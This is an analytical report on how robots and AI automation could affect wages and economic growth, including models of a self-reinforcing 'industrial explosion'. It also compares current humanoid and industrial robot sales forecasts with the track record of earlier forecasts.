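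A more basic problem is that the largest term in their estimate depends on the units used for capital. A lower labour share raises pay when capital is in dollars per hour worked, as they measure it, but the same term has the opposite sign when capital is in thousands of dollars per hour. Their accounting point that pay and labour's share can move separately is sound, and Tritsaris (2025) also finds this in simulations in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*. But because of the units problem, the 16% is weak evidence that robots will raise pay.

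Most recent models deal with software and give little direct guidance on robots. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their scenarios, and stop at 2030 largely for that reason. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they otherwise would, while everyone else, including builders and electricians, earns 34% more.

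That 34% gain exists because machines in the scenario can't do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models the same idea more simply. Once machines take over cognitive tasks, labour's share of income settles at about half for as long as people still have to do the physical ones, and then falls towards zero. In its numerical example the fall begins after 92 years, but that figure depends on assuming that computing grows 20% a year and that physical work requires a particular amount of it.

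*AI and Scale* (2026), a study of computer vision, may be the nearest guide to timing for robots because it includes the upfront cost of fitting a system to a task. It projects that vision systems will reach 23% of American firms, accounting for 60% of employment, by 2035. Labour's share of income falls at first, while firms can easily replace people with software, and recovers later as the remaining work becomes harder to automate. Robots also have high set-up costs, so large firms should again automate first. But robot hardware gets cheaper more slowly than computing, so in 2036 robots would probably still be in the first stage, with labour's share falling.

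### Finding other work

Changes in spending, as well as automation, move workers between sectors. When robots make goods cheaper, people spend part of the saving on things that still take human time, such as care, teaching and restaurant meals. Employers in those sectors then have to raise pay to attract staff, even though the work is no more productive, which is known as the Baumol effect. Barclays notes that sectors with strong productivity gains, such as manufacturing, have in the past shrunk as a share of GDP while more labour-intensive sectors grew.

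AI may at the same time be moving workers towards physical jobs. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models an economy in which AI grows as fast as computing while physical equipment and labour grow slowly. According to *How might AI shape the future of work?* (Stull, 2025), workers in the model move towards physical jobs, and their pay may rise, then fall as automation spreads, then rise again. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that office workers may look for manual jobs if AI lowers their pay far enough. The added competition for manual jobs would hold down pay even before robots arrived.

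Because changing occupation takes time, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, even though pay is rising quickly in the jobs that AI doesn't affect. In their model, people earn the full wage of a new occupation from the first day, which makes the change look less painful than it usually is. If robots took over warehouse and factory work in the same years, former office workers would compete with former packers for jobs such as caring for the elderly, while the better-paid trades would still require years of training.

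## Could robots that build robots make growth much faster within ten years?

The output estimates so far count robots that factories staffed by people would build. If robots could staff those factories themselves, they would add to their own number, and output could grow much faster than ordinary growth accounting allows. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. The argument has four steps:

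1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do.
2. The same AI can control machines well enough to do physical work.
3. Those machines can make more machines, along with the factories, materials and power stations they need.
4. Owners can reinvest the output at once, because they no longer have to wait for workers.

Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would have nobody to run them, but under full automation a country could also build robots to run them, so each round of investment would make the next one larger.

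*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) derives that robot numbers grow by themselves only if robots make new ones faster than old ones retire. If robots last three years, each has to contribute about one new robot a year for the stock to double annually. Today's robots contribute far less. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that can build 10,000 humanoids a year. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026), robots there unstack, load and carry materials alongside human staff.

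### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the process to begin before robots are ready. AI would direct human workers, watching through wearable sensors and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions would double each worker's output, better management would triple each firm's, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output roughly tenfold.

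That looks too high. The best firms do better partly because they have the best workers, so the first two factors overlap, and doubling the number of manual workers would require more equipment. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses American data in which a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as management. Bringing every plant up to the top plants' standard in those areas would therefore raise output by less than a fifth.

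In the second stage, robots run the factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could then double, assuming today's hardware and plentiful AI. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "bn", an obvious slip). At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and running factories around the clock and managing them better might cut this to one. They also estimate how soon a $100,000 humanoid would earn back its cost. Their initial figure is five months, but it rises to one to two years after they allow for building new factories and for the extra expense of building quickly. Cheaper engineering lowers it to about a year.

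Their main text settles on "the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The difference matters because later doublings build on the first. As makers gain experience, costs fall, and if robots become half as expensive to make, the stock can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar think this would take between one and five doublings. If the first doubling takes $T_1$ years and the growth rate doubles after every $k$ doublings, the time for $n$ doublings is

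$$T_1 \times \frac{1-2^{-n/k}}{1-2^{-1/k}}$$

If the first doubling takes one year ($T_1 = 1$) and the doubling time halves every three doublings ($k = 3$), ten doublings take 4.4 years. If the first doubling takes three years, they take 13. The calculation also assumes that everything robots need gets cheaper at the same pace as the robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-improving input, such as buildings, could hold back the rest.

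Their last stage is nanotechnology: tiny machines whose numbers might double in days or weeks. The evidence is that fruit flies and rats can multiply that fast, but this is a weak guide to what engineers could build by 2036.

### An economy that makes steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, including robots. Making $100 of machines a year uses up $50 of steel. Producing $1 a year of either product takes $1 worth of machines, so the economy uses $150 of machines, $100 to make machines and $50 to make steel. A tenth of all the machines wear out each year.

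Of the $100 of new machines, $15 worth replace old ones and $85 worth add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 57% a year and doubles every 1.2 years. If the machines needed people to run them and the workforce grew by 1% a year, nearly all of the added machines would stand idle.

Steel and machine production also have to grow together. If only $30 worth of the machines made steel, the economy could make just $60 worth of new machines a year, however many machines it had for making them. To make more, it would first have to build more steelworks.

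Governments publish input-output tables that record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. In the notation of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with consumption and trade set to zero, the balance is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's output. For each dollar of output, $A$ gives the materials used up, $D$ the replacement of worn-out equipment, and $B$ the equipment required. The maximum growth rate is the $g$ at which all industries can expand at the same rate.

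### How fast could a whole economy double?

Binder applied this method to American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He replaced workers with robots and computers and kept every other production method the same. The table gives the doubling times implied by the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each line adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption added | Equipment used as it is now | Equipment used around the clock |
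|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots has surprisingly little effect. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the second line rises only to 2.1 and 1.5 years. Robot making would be 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. The high cost of today's humanoids is therefore a weak reason to doubt the conclusion, as long as the robots can do the work without supervision.

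Binder considers his rates conservative because today's factories save on labour by using a lot of equipment. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets firms drop offices that exist only for staff, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use methods from as far back as 1947, when factories had more workers and fewer machines. The doubling time then falls to four to eight months. He acknowledges that some of this rests on heavy extrapolation.

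Standard growth models give slower growth than Binder's, though his figures don't translate directly into GDP because he measures physical output in an economy that makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and raises growth from about 2% a year to 18%, which would double output about every four years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews several such models and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive".

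### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy is far from the one in the table. It makes many restaurant meals and few machine tools, much like the example economy with too little steel. Binder models the transition between them in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, holding consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal output double within months because the country starts out making so little of what it would need. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because the sector is already large and its plants are expensive.

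If machines run around the clock, investors reinvest half of output and new capacity takes six months to build, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Without the construction delay or the extra consumption, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. The robot stock passes 20 million in about the fourth year, roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates of how fast factories could expand.

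In a simpler version of the model, investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP in the sector each year, the share that now goes into physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%. Early hesitation by investors would therefore not prevent an industrial explosion, but it could easily delay the results past 2036.

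### Hands, repairs and know-how

Some good evidence supports the second premise, that an AI able to do any remote job can also run a robot. Binder notes that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-pronged hook, so a competent mind can clearly do skilled work through crude hardware.

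However, people used those manipulators where nobody could safely go, so the machines did not have to be fast or cheap. Expert operators in the shirt-folding trial also found that good control is not always enough.

Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack the touch sensors for skilled work, and he has called the idea of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). Binder replies that machines don't have to use human tools, since a factory can mount a screwdriver directly on an arm. That works well for new factories but less well for repairing old ones, and most of the power stations and mines that an expanding economy would rely on at first already exist.

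Lee worries more about durability than touch. In his exchange with Cotra, he says that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would never earn back its cost, and that going from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. He also doubts that AI would have enough knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Cotra replies that chip companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error.

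Cotra and Lee forecast whether an AI population could maintain and expand itself if every human died, which is a stricter condition than an industrial explosion. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the probability below 10% within twenty. Part of Cotra's estimate comes from a different route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines. Lee's estimate is also an imperfect guide to the chance of an industrial explosion, because output could grow very fast while people still did some of the work.

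### How much could people still hold back?

Lee expects robots to take over 95–99% of many jobs and leave the last part to a person. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise in such a world. In Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the formula comes to

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $f$ is the share of tasks left to people and $\sigma$ is the elasticity from the weak-link formula. Here too machines do unlimited work on everything else, but displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks.

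With $\sigma$ at one third, output rises about 32-fold if a tenth of tasks stay human, and eightfold if a quarter do. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which over ten years means a rise of about 14-fold. Growth that fast could therefore last the decade if a tenth of tasks stay human, but not if a quarter do.

Lee's last 1% hardly matters by this formula, but he also points out that if a Chilean mine needs a person for a few odd jobs, somebody has to be there. A thousand sites that each need ten minutes of human help a day need about 167 hours in total, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The real number may be far higher, because people can't travel between the sites quickly enough. Lee thinks an economy like this would need tens of millions of people. The world has many more workers than that, so the harder problem would be getting people with the right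 skills to the right places.

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI could tell an unskilled person on site what to do, which would reduce the problem. Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating tasks at a steady pace gives slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. They say general-purpose robotics could plausibly lag behind other automation, which would delay the fastest growth.

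### Building time, energy and ore

A factory adds nothing until somebody finishes it. In the example economy, if new machines took $L$ years to come into use, the growth rate would solve

$$g = 0.67\,e^{-gL} - 0.1$$

where 0.67 is the $100 of yearly machine output divided by the $150 in use. A one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.9 years, and a two-year delay to 2.5. The penalty grows with the growth rate, because capital tied up in a building site misses more growth elsewhere.

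Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time today at six to nine months. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's fast scenario also assumes that regulators cause no delays. Concrete still has to harden, but power lines don't have to wait for public hearings or environmental reviews. That is his least believable assumption about rich democracies, and it matters most for electricity, which grows slowest in his model.

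Minerals are a smaller obstacle. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to dig lower-grade ore, but mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer. Binder estimates that building the equipment for a fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries, or on nuclear power, would double in about a year and a half instead of ten or eleven months. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the four hours of battery storage in the solar case were nowhere near enough, and Binder agreed.

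Another reader thought that advanced chips would be the main limit on growth. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, so producers could make up for long building times by starting more plants at once. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry, and Binder said he had not investigated chips in detail. The reader's concern seems justified for the years before 2036, because every robot in the model depends on computing.

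### Who would buy the output?

A third reader asked who would want a new car every other day. Fast growth doesn't require such demand, because most of the output in Binder's model is machinery for making more machinery. People must eventually want what the machinery produces, but Binder notes that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings.

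If people consumed half of the output, Binder's economy would still double every 20 months. He thinks companies and governments would reinvest more than half to keep up with their rivals. Two countries might start with equal production and each be able to grow 80% a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the second will produce less than half as much as the first after two years. This pressure seems more likely between military rivals than between democracies whose voters want higher living standards right away.

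In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, with no improvement in technology, growth passes 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where $c$ is the cost of an AI system that replaces one worker and $s$ is the share of output that goes into investment. They put $c$ at about $15,000 for computing alone, so a savings rate of 20% is enough.

That figure leaves out robot bodies. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, or about $90,000 each. If each one replaced 1.25 workers, as a robot at half human speed would, the bodies would cost $72,000 per physical worker replaced. Physical tasks take 46% of American working hours, so the average cost per worker would rise to about $48,000 and the savings rate to 45%. A few East Asian countries have had savings rates about that high. Cheaper robots would lower the figure, and robots that lasted three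 years would raise it.

### Could governments stop it?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. Besides unautomated tasks, resources and slow progress, the objections concern regulation, unreliable AI, harder research, poor statistics and people's preference for human work. They judge most of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they give only about even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to it by 2100, which is much further away than ten years.

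On regulation, they cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both machines and workers out, and the government dropped the restrictions. Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another.

Both replies are about whether governments could stop growth for good. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when AI will match people. But a few years of delay decides the answer for a forecast that ends in 2036, so rules on power lines, mines and robot safety could decide it even if international competition ended them after a few years.

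### Does AI speed up robotics research?

Growth would speed up sooner if AI accelerated the development of capable robots. Binder wrote that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI was producing original proofs of long-standing open problems. Robotics research also involves a lot of code, for training models, simulating robots and designing parts.

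Most accounts of this kind, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* complains, assume that powerful AI would "solve robotics" without saying what exactly needs solving. How much AI helps depends on how much of the work waits for hardware. If that share is $h$, and AI makes the rest $m$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/m}$$

If a project spent half its time on physical experiments and AI did everything else ten times faster, the whole project would run about 1.8 times as fast. However fast AI did the rest, the project could not run more than twice as fast unless the experiments also sped up.

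Laboratories can reduce $h$ by buying more robots. At two minutes each, the roughly 3,000 trials needed to show 99.9% reliability take one robot 100 hours, but fifty robots can finish them in two hours. Wear tests are harder to shorten, because testing whether a gearbox lasts 15,000 hours takes 20 months of continuous running unless engineers find a reliable way to speed up the wear. AI should therefore speed up learned control much more than the development of durable hands and joints. Davidson and Hadshar similarly think that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI software.

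The uncertainty about robot hands affects how soon this could happen. If Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good control, faster software research could bring useful robots within a few years, but if Lee is right about hardware, most of the benefit from that research would come after the ten years this forecast covers.

### What would have to happen by 2030?

Binder's middle case, with half of output reinvested and six-month construction delays, gives a rough timetable for electricity, his preferred measure of the economy's size.

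| Full automation becomes possible at the start of | Electricity output doubles | Doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 2030 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 2032 | 2036 | 2038 |

Dramatic growth before the end of 2036 would require AI to do nearly all cognitive work, including factory engineering, by about 2030. Robots would need to work unsupervised at close to human speed and last for years. Governments would have to approve power stations and factories in months, and investors would have to commit a tenth or more of GDP to the project almost immediately. The model assumes every sector is ready to automate from the start, so the real dates would probably be later.

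Binder's analysis, which he discusses in the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely one is, as a reader who reposted the interview commented. The arithmetic of reinvestment is sound, and the first premise is becoming easier to believe, but robots were still failing most improvised tasks in the autumn of 2026. The chance that automation doubles electricity output by the end of 2036 is probably below one in ten, and the chance that a build-out has visibly started by then is perhaps one in four.

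Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two to three years. Cotra wants to track how fast robot hands improve and how many steps in chip and power production still need people. Lee would look at the cost of humanoids and how easily owners can repair them. Orders for machine tools would be another early sign. Binder expects a build-out to begin with investors bidding for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and draw more people into factories before robots replaced them.

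## What do current forecasts say, and how well have past ones done?

Forecasts of humanoid sales in 2035 range from about 700,000 to 6.5 million robots. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly a result of forecasters measuring different things. Several older forecasts have reached their target dates, so we can also check which kinds came close.

### Units, revenue, abilities and effects

Most headline forecasts are for the number of robots sold in a year or the number in use. Morgan Stanley projects a billion humanoids in use by 2050, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

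Revenue forecasts multiply the number of robots sold by their price, so if prices fall, revenue can stall even while robots spread quickly. Many forecasts estimate a total addressable market, which is what suppliers would earn if every suitable customer bought. According to ABI Research's *AI-Powered Robotics Set to Unlock US$150 Billion Opportunity*, this market will be worth $150 billion in 2036 for robots of all shapes that use foundation models, including $30 billion in manufacturing and $21 billion in warehousing. Actual revenue could be a small fraction of that.

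A capability forecast gives a date by which a robot will be able to do something, whether or not anyone buys the robot. Metaculus, a website that scores the accuracy of people's predictions, has many of these forecasts. One of its pages of robotics questions, *Questions by exmateriae*, includes the announcement of a series with Epoch AI.

Forecasts of economic effects are rarer and depend on all the others. In a Goldman Sachs scenario, humanoids add between 1% and 6% to carmakers' gross margins, depending on whether adoption is 10% or 50% and whether a robot costs $20,000 or $60,000. 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用* describes the August 2026 study that contains the scenario.

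The table collects the main current forecasts. Its Morgan Stanley figures are from Chen's *China's robot rush* (2026), and Berg Insight's are from AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). The lowest figure for 2035 is from Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). The question about a $20,000 robot is from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*.

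| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | Humanoids sold per year in China | 50,000 in 2026; 446,000 in 2030 | Trades and recommends robot shares |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Humanoids sold per year worldwide | 75,000 in 2026; 890,000 in 2030; 6.5 million in 2035 | Seeks business from the companies it covers |
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | Humanoids sold per year worldwide | Over 700,000 in 2035 | Sells market reports |
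| Berg Insight, September 2026 | Humanoids sold per year worldwide, probably full-size only | 16,000 in 2026; 26 million in 2040 | Sells market reports |
| ABI Research, 2026 | Addressable market for robots using foundation models | $150 billion in 2036 | Sells market reports |
| IFR, September 2026 | Industrial robots installed per year | 655,000 in 2026; 806,000 in 2029 | Represents robot makers |
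| Metaculus, July 2026 | Chance that a general-purpose robot that learns from video costs under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% (112 forecasters) | Scores for accuracy |
| Metaculus robotics questions, late 2026 | Date when general-purpose robots can build a small house alone | August 2032 (16 forecasters) | Scores for accuracy |
| Executives surveyed by Goldman Sachs, 2026 | General-purpose robots automate at least 10% of workflows within 3–5 years | About 40% expect it | Possible buyers |

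Even the figures for 2026 differ almost fivefold. Morgan Stanley leaves out robots that makers keep for themselves and expects about 15,000 full-size robots to be sold in China this year, 30% of Chinese sales. That is close to Berg's 16,000, so Berg probably counts only full-size machines. Berg's announcement gives a growth rate of 63.7% a year, but going from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040 would take 70%. The lower rate fits 15 years of growth, so the 16,000 may be a figure for 2025.

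The forecasters on Metaculus have no stake in robot sales, but few people answer each question. In October 2025, 23 of them expected makers to sell 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031, according to Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). That is more than Goldman's figures imply for humanoids of all kinds by then, which is fewer than 2 million, and homes are among the hardest places for robots to work.

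The results of expert surveys are sensitive to wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

### How a bank builds its number

A bank usually starts with the workers whom robots could replace, assumes what share of them robots will replace, and multiplies by a price:

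$$\text{robots in use} = \frac{W \times q}{r}, \qquad \text{revenue} = \text{robots sold} \times \text{price}$$

Here $W$ is the number of workers in suitable jobs, $q$ is the share of those jobs that robots take over, and $r$ is the number of workers each robot replaces.

*Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), an earlier Goldman Sachs report, applied this to car making and four kinds of dangerous work. Its figures imply about 23 million workers worldwide if each robot replaces one worker.

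| Share of jobs robots take over | Robots needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 million |
| 10% | 2.29 million |
| 15% | 3.44 million |

Each percentage point adds about 229,000 robots, worth $6 billion at $27,000 each, the average price implied by the report's 2035 forecast. Nothing in the calculation shows whether 5% or 15% is right. Nearly half of the robots would replace coal miners, but nobody has yet shown a humanoid doing useful work in a coal mine. The report's payback calculation assumes that a robot is twice as efficient as a person. If that were true of these jobs, employers would need only half as many robots.

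The adoption curve then converts the total into yearly sales, which depend as much on the curve's timing as on its height. Suppose robots eventually take over 15% of these jobs along an S-shaped curve with a growth rate of 0.6, reaching the halfway point in 2035. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, makers would sell about 860,000 robots in 2035. If the halfway point came two years later, they would sell about 530,000 that year, almost 40% fewer, even though the final number of robots would be the same.

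The banks' assumptions have changed a lot between forecasts. Goldman's first forecast, in 2022, implied sales of about 350,000 humanoid robots in 2035. Goldman raised this to 1.4 million in January 2024 and to 6.5 million in August 2026, nearly 19 times the 2022 figure.

In June 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of humanoid robot sales in China from 28,000 to 50,000 for 2026 and from 262,000 to 446,000 for 2030. The implied growth rate between those years barely changed, from 75% a year to 73%, so the higher 2030 forecast mostly reflects higher expected sales in 2026.

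Banks also profit when investors take an interest in robotics shares. Morgan Stanley lifted its target price for the parts supplier Leaderdrive from 269 to 464 yuan when it raised its robot forecast, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). Du and Isayama's report warns at the start that Goldman may have a conflict of interest. This possible bias is a reason to be cautious about the banks' forecasts for distant years, though their near-term forecasts have so far been too low.

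### Industrial robots

IFR has the longest record to check, because its yearly reports usually forecast installations three years ahead. The table compares eight of those forecasts with the count IFR first published for the target year.

| Report | Target year | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2017 | 288,000 | 381,000 | −24% |
| 2015 | 2018 | 400,000 | 422,000 | −5% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 373,000 | +11% |
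| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | 384,000 | +36% |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 517,000 | +22% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 518,000 | 542,000 | −4% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 600,000 | +15% |

IFR's forecasts were too high or too low by about 15% on average. Assuming that installations would stay at the latest known level would have missed by about 31%, so the forecasts were useful. The largest errors followed the 2017 boom, when IFR expected rapid growth to continue. The pandemic explains only part of the 2020 miss, because installations had already fallen in 2019.

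Boston Consulting Group published a bolder forecast in 2015. It expected growth in robot investment to speed up from 2–3% a year to about 10%, and robots' share of manufacturing tasks to rise from around 10% to 25% by 2025. The first prediction was close, as yearly installations grew by about 9% a year from 2014 to 2025. The second got the headlines, but it can't be checked because nobody measures robots' share of manufacturing tasks.

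Employers have been less accurate in forecasting their own automation. In a 2018 World Economic Forum survey, they estimated that machines did 29% of the hours of work in their companies and would do 42% by 2022. The Forum's 2023 report put the share at 34%, an increase of 5 points instead of the expected 13. This is a reason to discount the expectation, now held by 40% of executives, that general-purpose robots will automate a tenth of their workflows within five years.

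### Self-driving cars and laundry

Developers of self-driving cars were much too optimistic. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in ride services by 2021, then shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Waymo succeeded, but it was also late. In March 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Eight years later it has about 4,000 cars and gives fewer than 100,000 rides a day.

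Goldman Sachs expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 last year to a million in 2030 and 6 million in 2035. To reach a million, the fleet would have to grow 2.7-fold a year for five years. Waymo's rides grew faster than that for a while, but their growth has since slowed.

AI researchers made a similar mistake about household work. In a 2016 survey, also led by Grace, they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee within about six years. Ten years later, Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. Demonstrations of driving and folding both came early, but forecasters underestimated how long it would take to make the systems fast and reliable.

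### Humanoids sold faster than expected

Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla planned internally to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he thought several thousand was more likely. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to research that Fortune (2026) cites. The Chinese company Agibot aimed for up to 5,000 and shipped more. Part of the reason for the difference is that a maker can sell laboratories and training centres a robot that can't yet do a job, whereas Tesla meant to put its robots to work in its own factories.

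Forecasters outside the industry underestimated total humanoid sales. Morgan Stanley first forecast 14,000 humanoids for China in 2026. Makers worldwide shipped at least 22,000 in the first half of that year, and Chinese companies account for more than 80% of the market, so those companies probably passed the full-year figure within six months. Goldman's first report included a pessimistic case in which companies abandoned humanoids by 2028.

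That report also forecast that humanoids would become economically viable in factories between 2025 and 2028, and Du and Isayama brought those dates forward by a year. At the end of 2026, most factory projects are still trials, and Interact Analysis doesn't expect the commercial turning point until 2032. Goldman's sales forecast was too low, and its dates for economic viability may prove too early. It had assumed that robots would sell once they could pay for themselves, but state money, research and investors' hopes created a market before then.

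State of AI, a yearly report on the industry, by contrast predicted that investment in humanoids would tail off because companies would struggle to find customers. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The report's explanation, that it was "right about the product and wrong about the capital", also fits the sales record.

Some Metaculus forecasters may also have been too cautious. In June 2025 they gave Tesla a 10% chance of building 1,000 identical humanoid robots before 2028. Tesla has since begun building production-quality units and has a year left, although the question also requires them to work without human control.

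### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how likely computers and robots were to take over each of 702 American occupations. They and other researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on O\*NET ratings of how much dexterity, originality and social skill each job requires.

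Frey and Osborne's model gave 47% of American jobs a more than 70% probability of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what would be technically possible, not predicting how many jobs would disappear. A 2016 OECD study that looked at the tasks people do within each occupation put the share of highly automatable jobs at only 9%.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares the scores with what happened in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024.

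| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30–70%) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The scores separated the low-risk jobs from the rest but ranked the moderate-risk and high-risk groups in the wrong order. The order is reversed because the averages count every occupation equally, and employment in one small occupation, fashion and other models, rose by 131%. Without that occupation, employment in the high-risk group fell by about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group. Pay rose in all three groups, but consumer prices rose by about 23%, so real pay barely changed outside the high-risk group.

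The study offers little evidence about robots. Broady and colleagues took their occupations from a list of those most and least suited to Microsoft's AI assistant, so the sample does not fairly represent the 702 occupations. They make no claim about causes, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period they studied.

The 21 mostly manual high-risk occupations shrank by about 3% on average, while the other high-risk occupations, leaving out people who work as models, shrank by about 11%. Employment of telemarketers and switchboard operators, much of whose work software could do, fell by around half. Employment of forklift drivers, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 93% probability of automation, grew by 28%. Frey and Osborne were probably right that much of a forklift driver's job is technically automatable, but warehouses were hiring faster than they were automating.

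### Which forecasts to trust

The most accurate forecasts were for products that already had repeat buyers. Factories had bought robot arms for decades, so IFR could extrapolate from their plans and budgets, and its errors came mostly from the business cycle. If its forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 has a typical error, the true figure will be between about 690,000 and 930,000.

Forecasts of humanoid sales have no such track record. They depend on when robots become useful, and an error of two or three years in that date changes the sales forecast severalfold. A reader could reasonably treat the 2030 figures as uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the 2035 figures by more. Sales could also fall if laboratories stopped buying.

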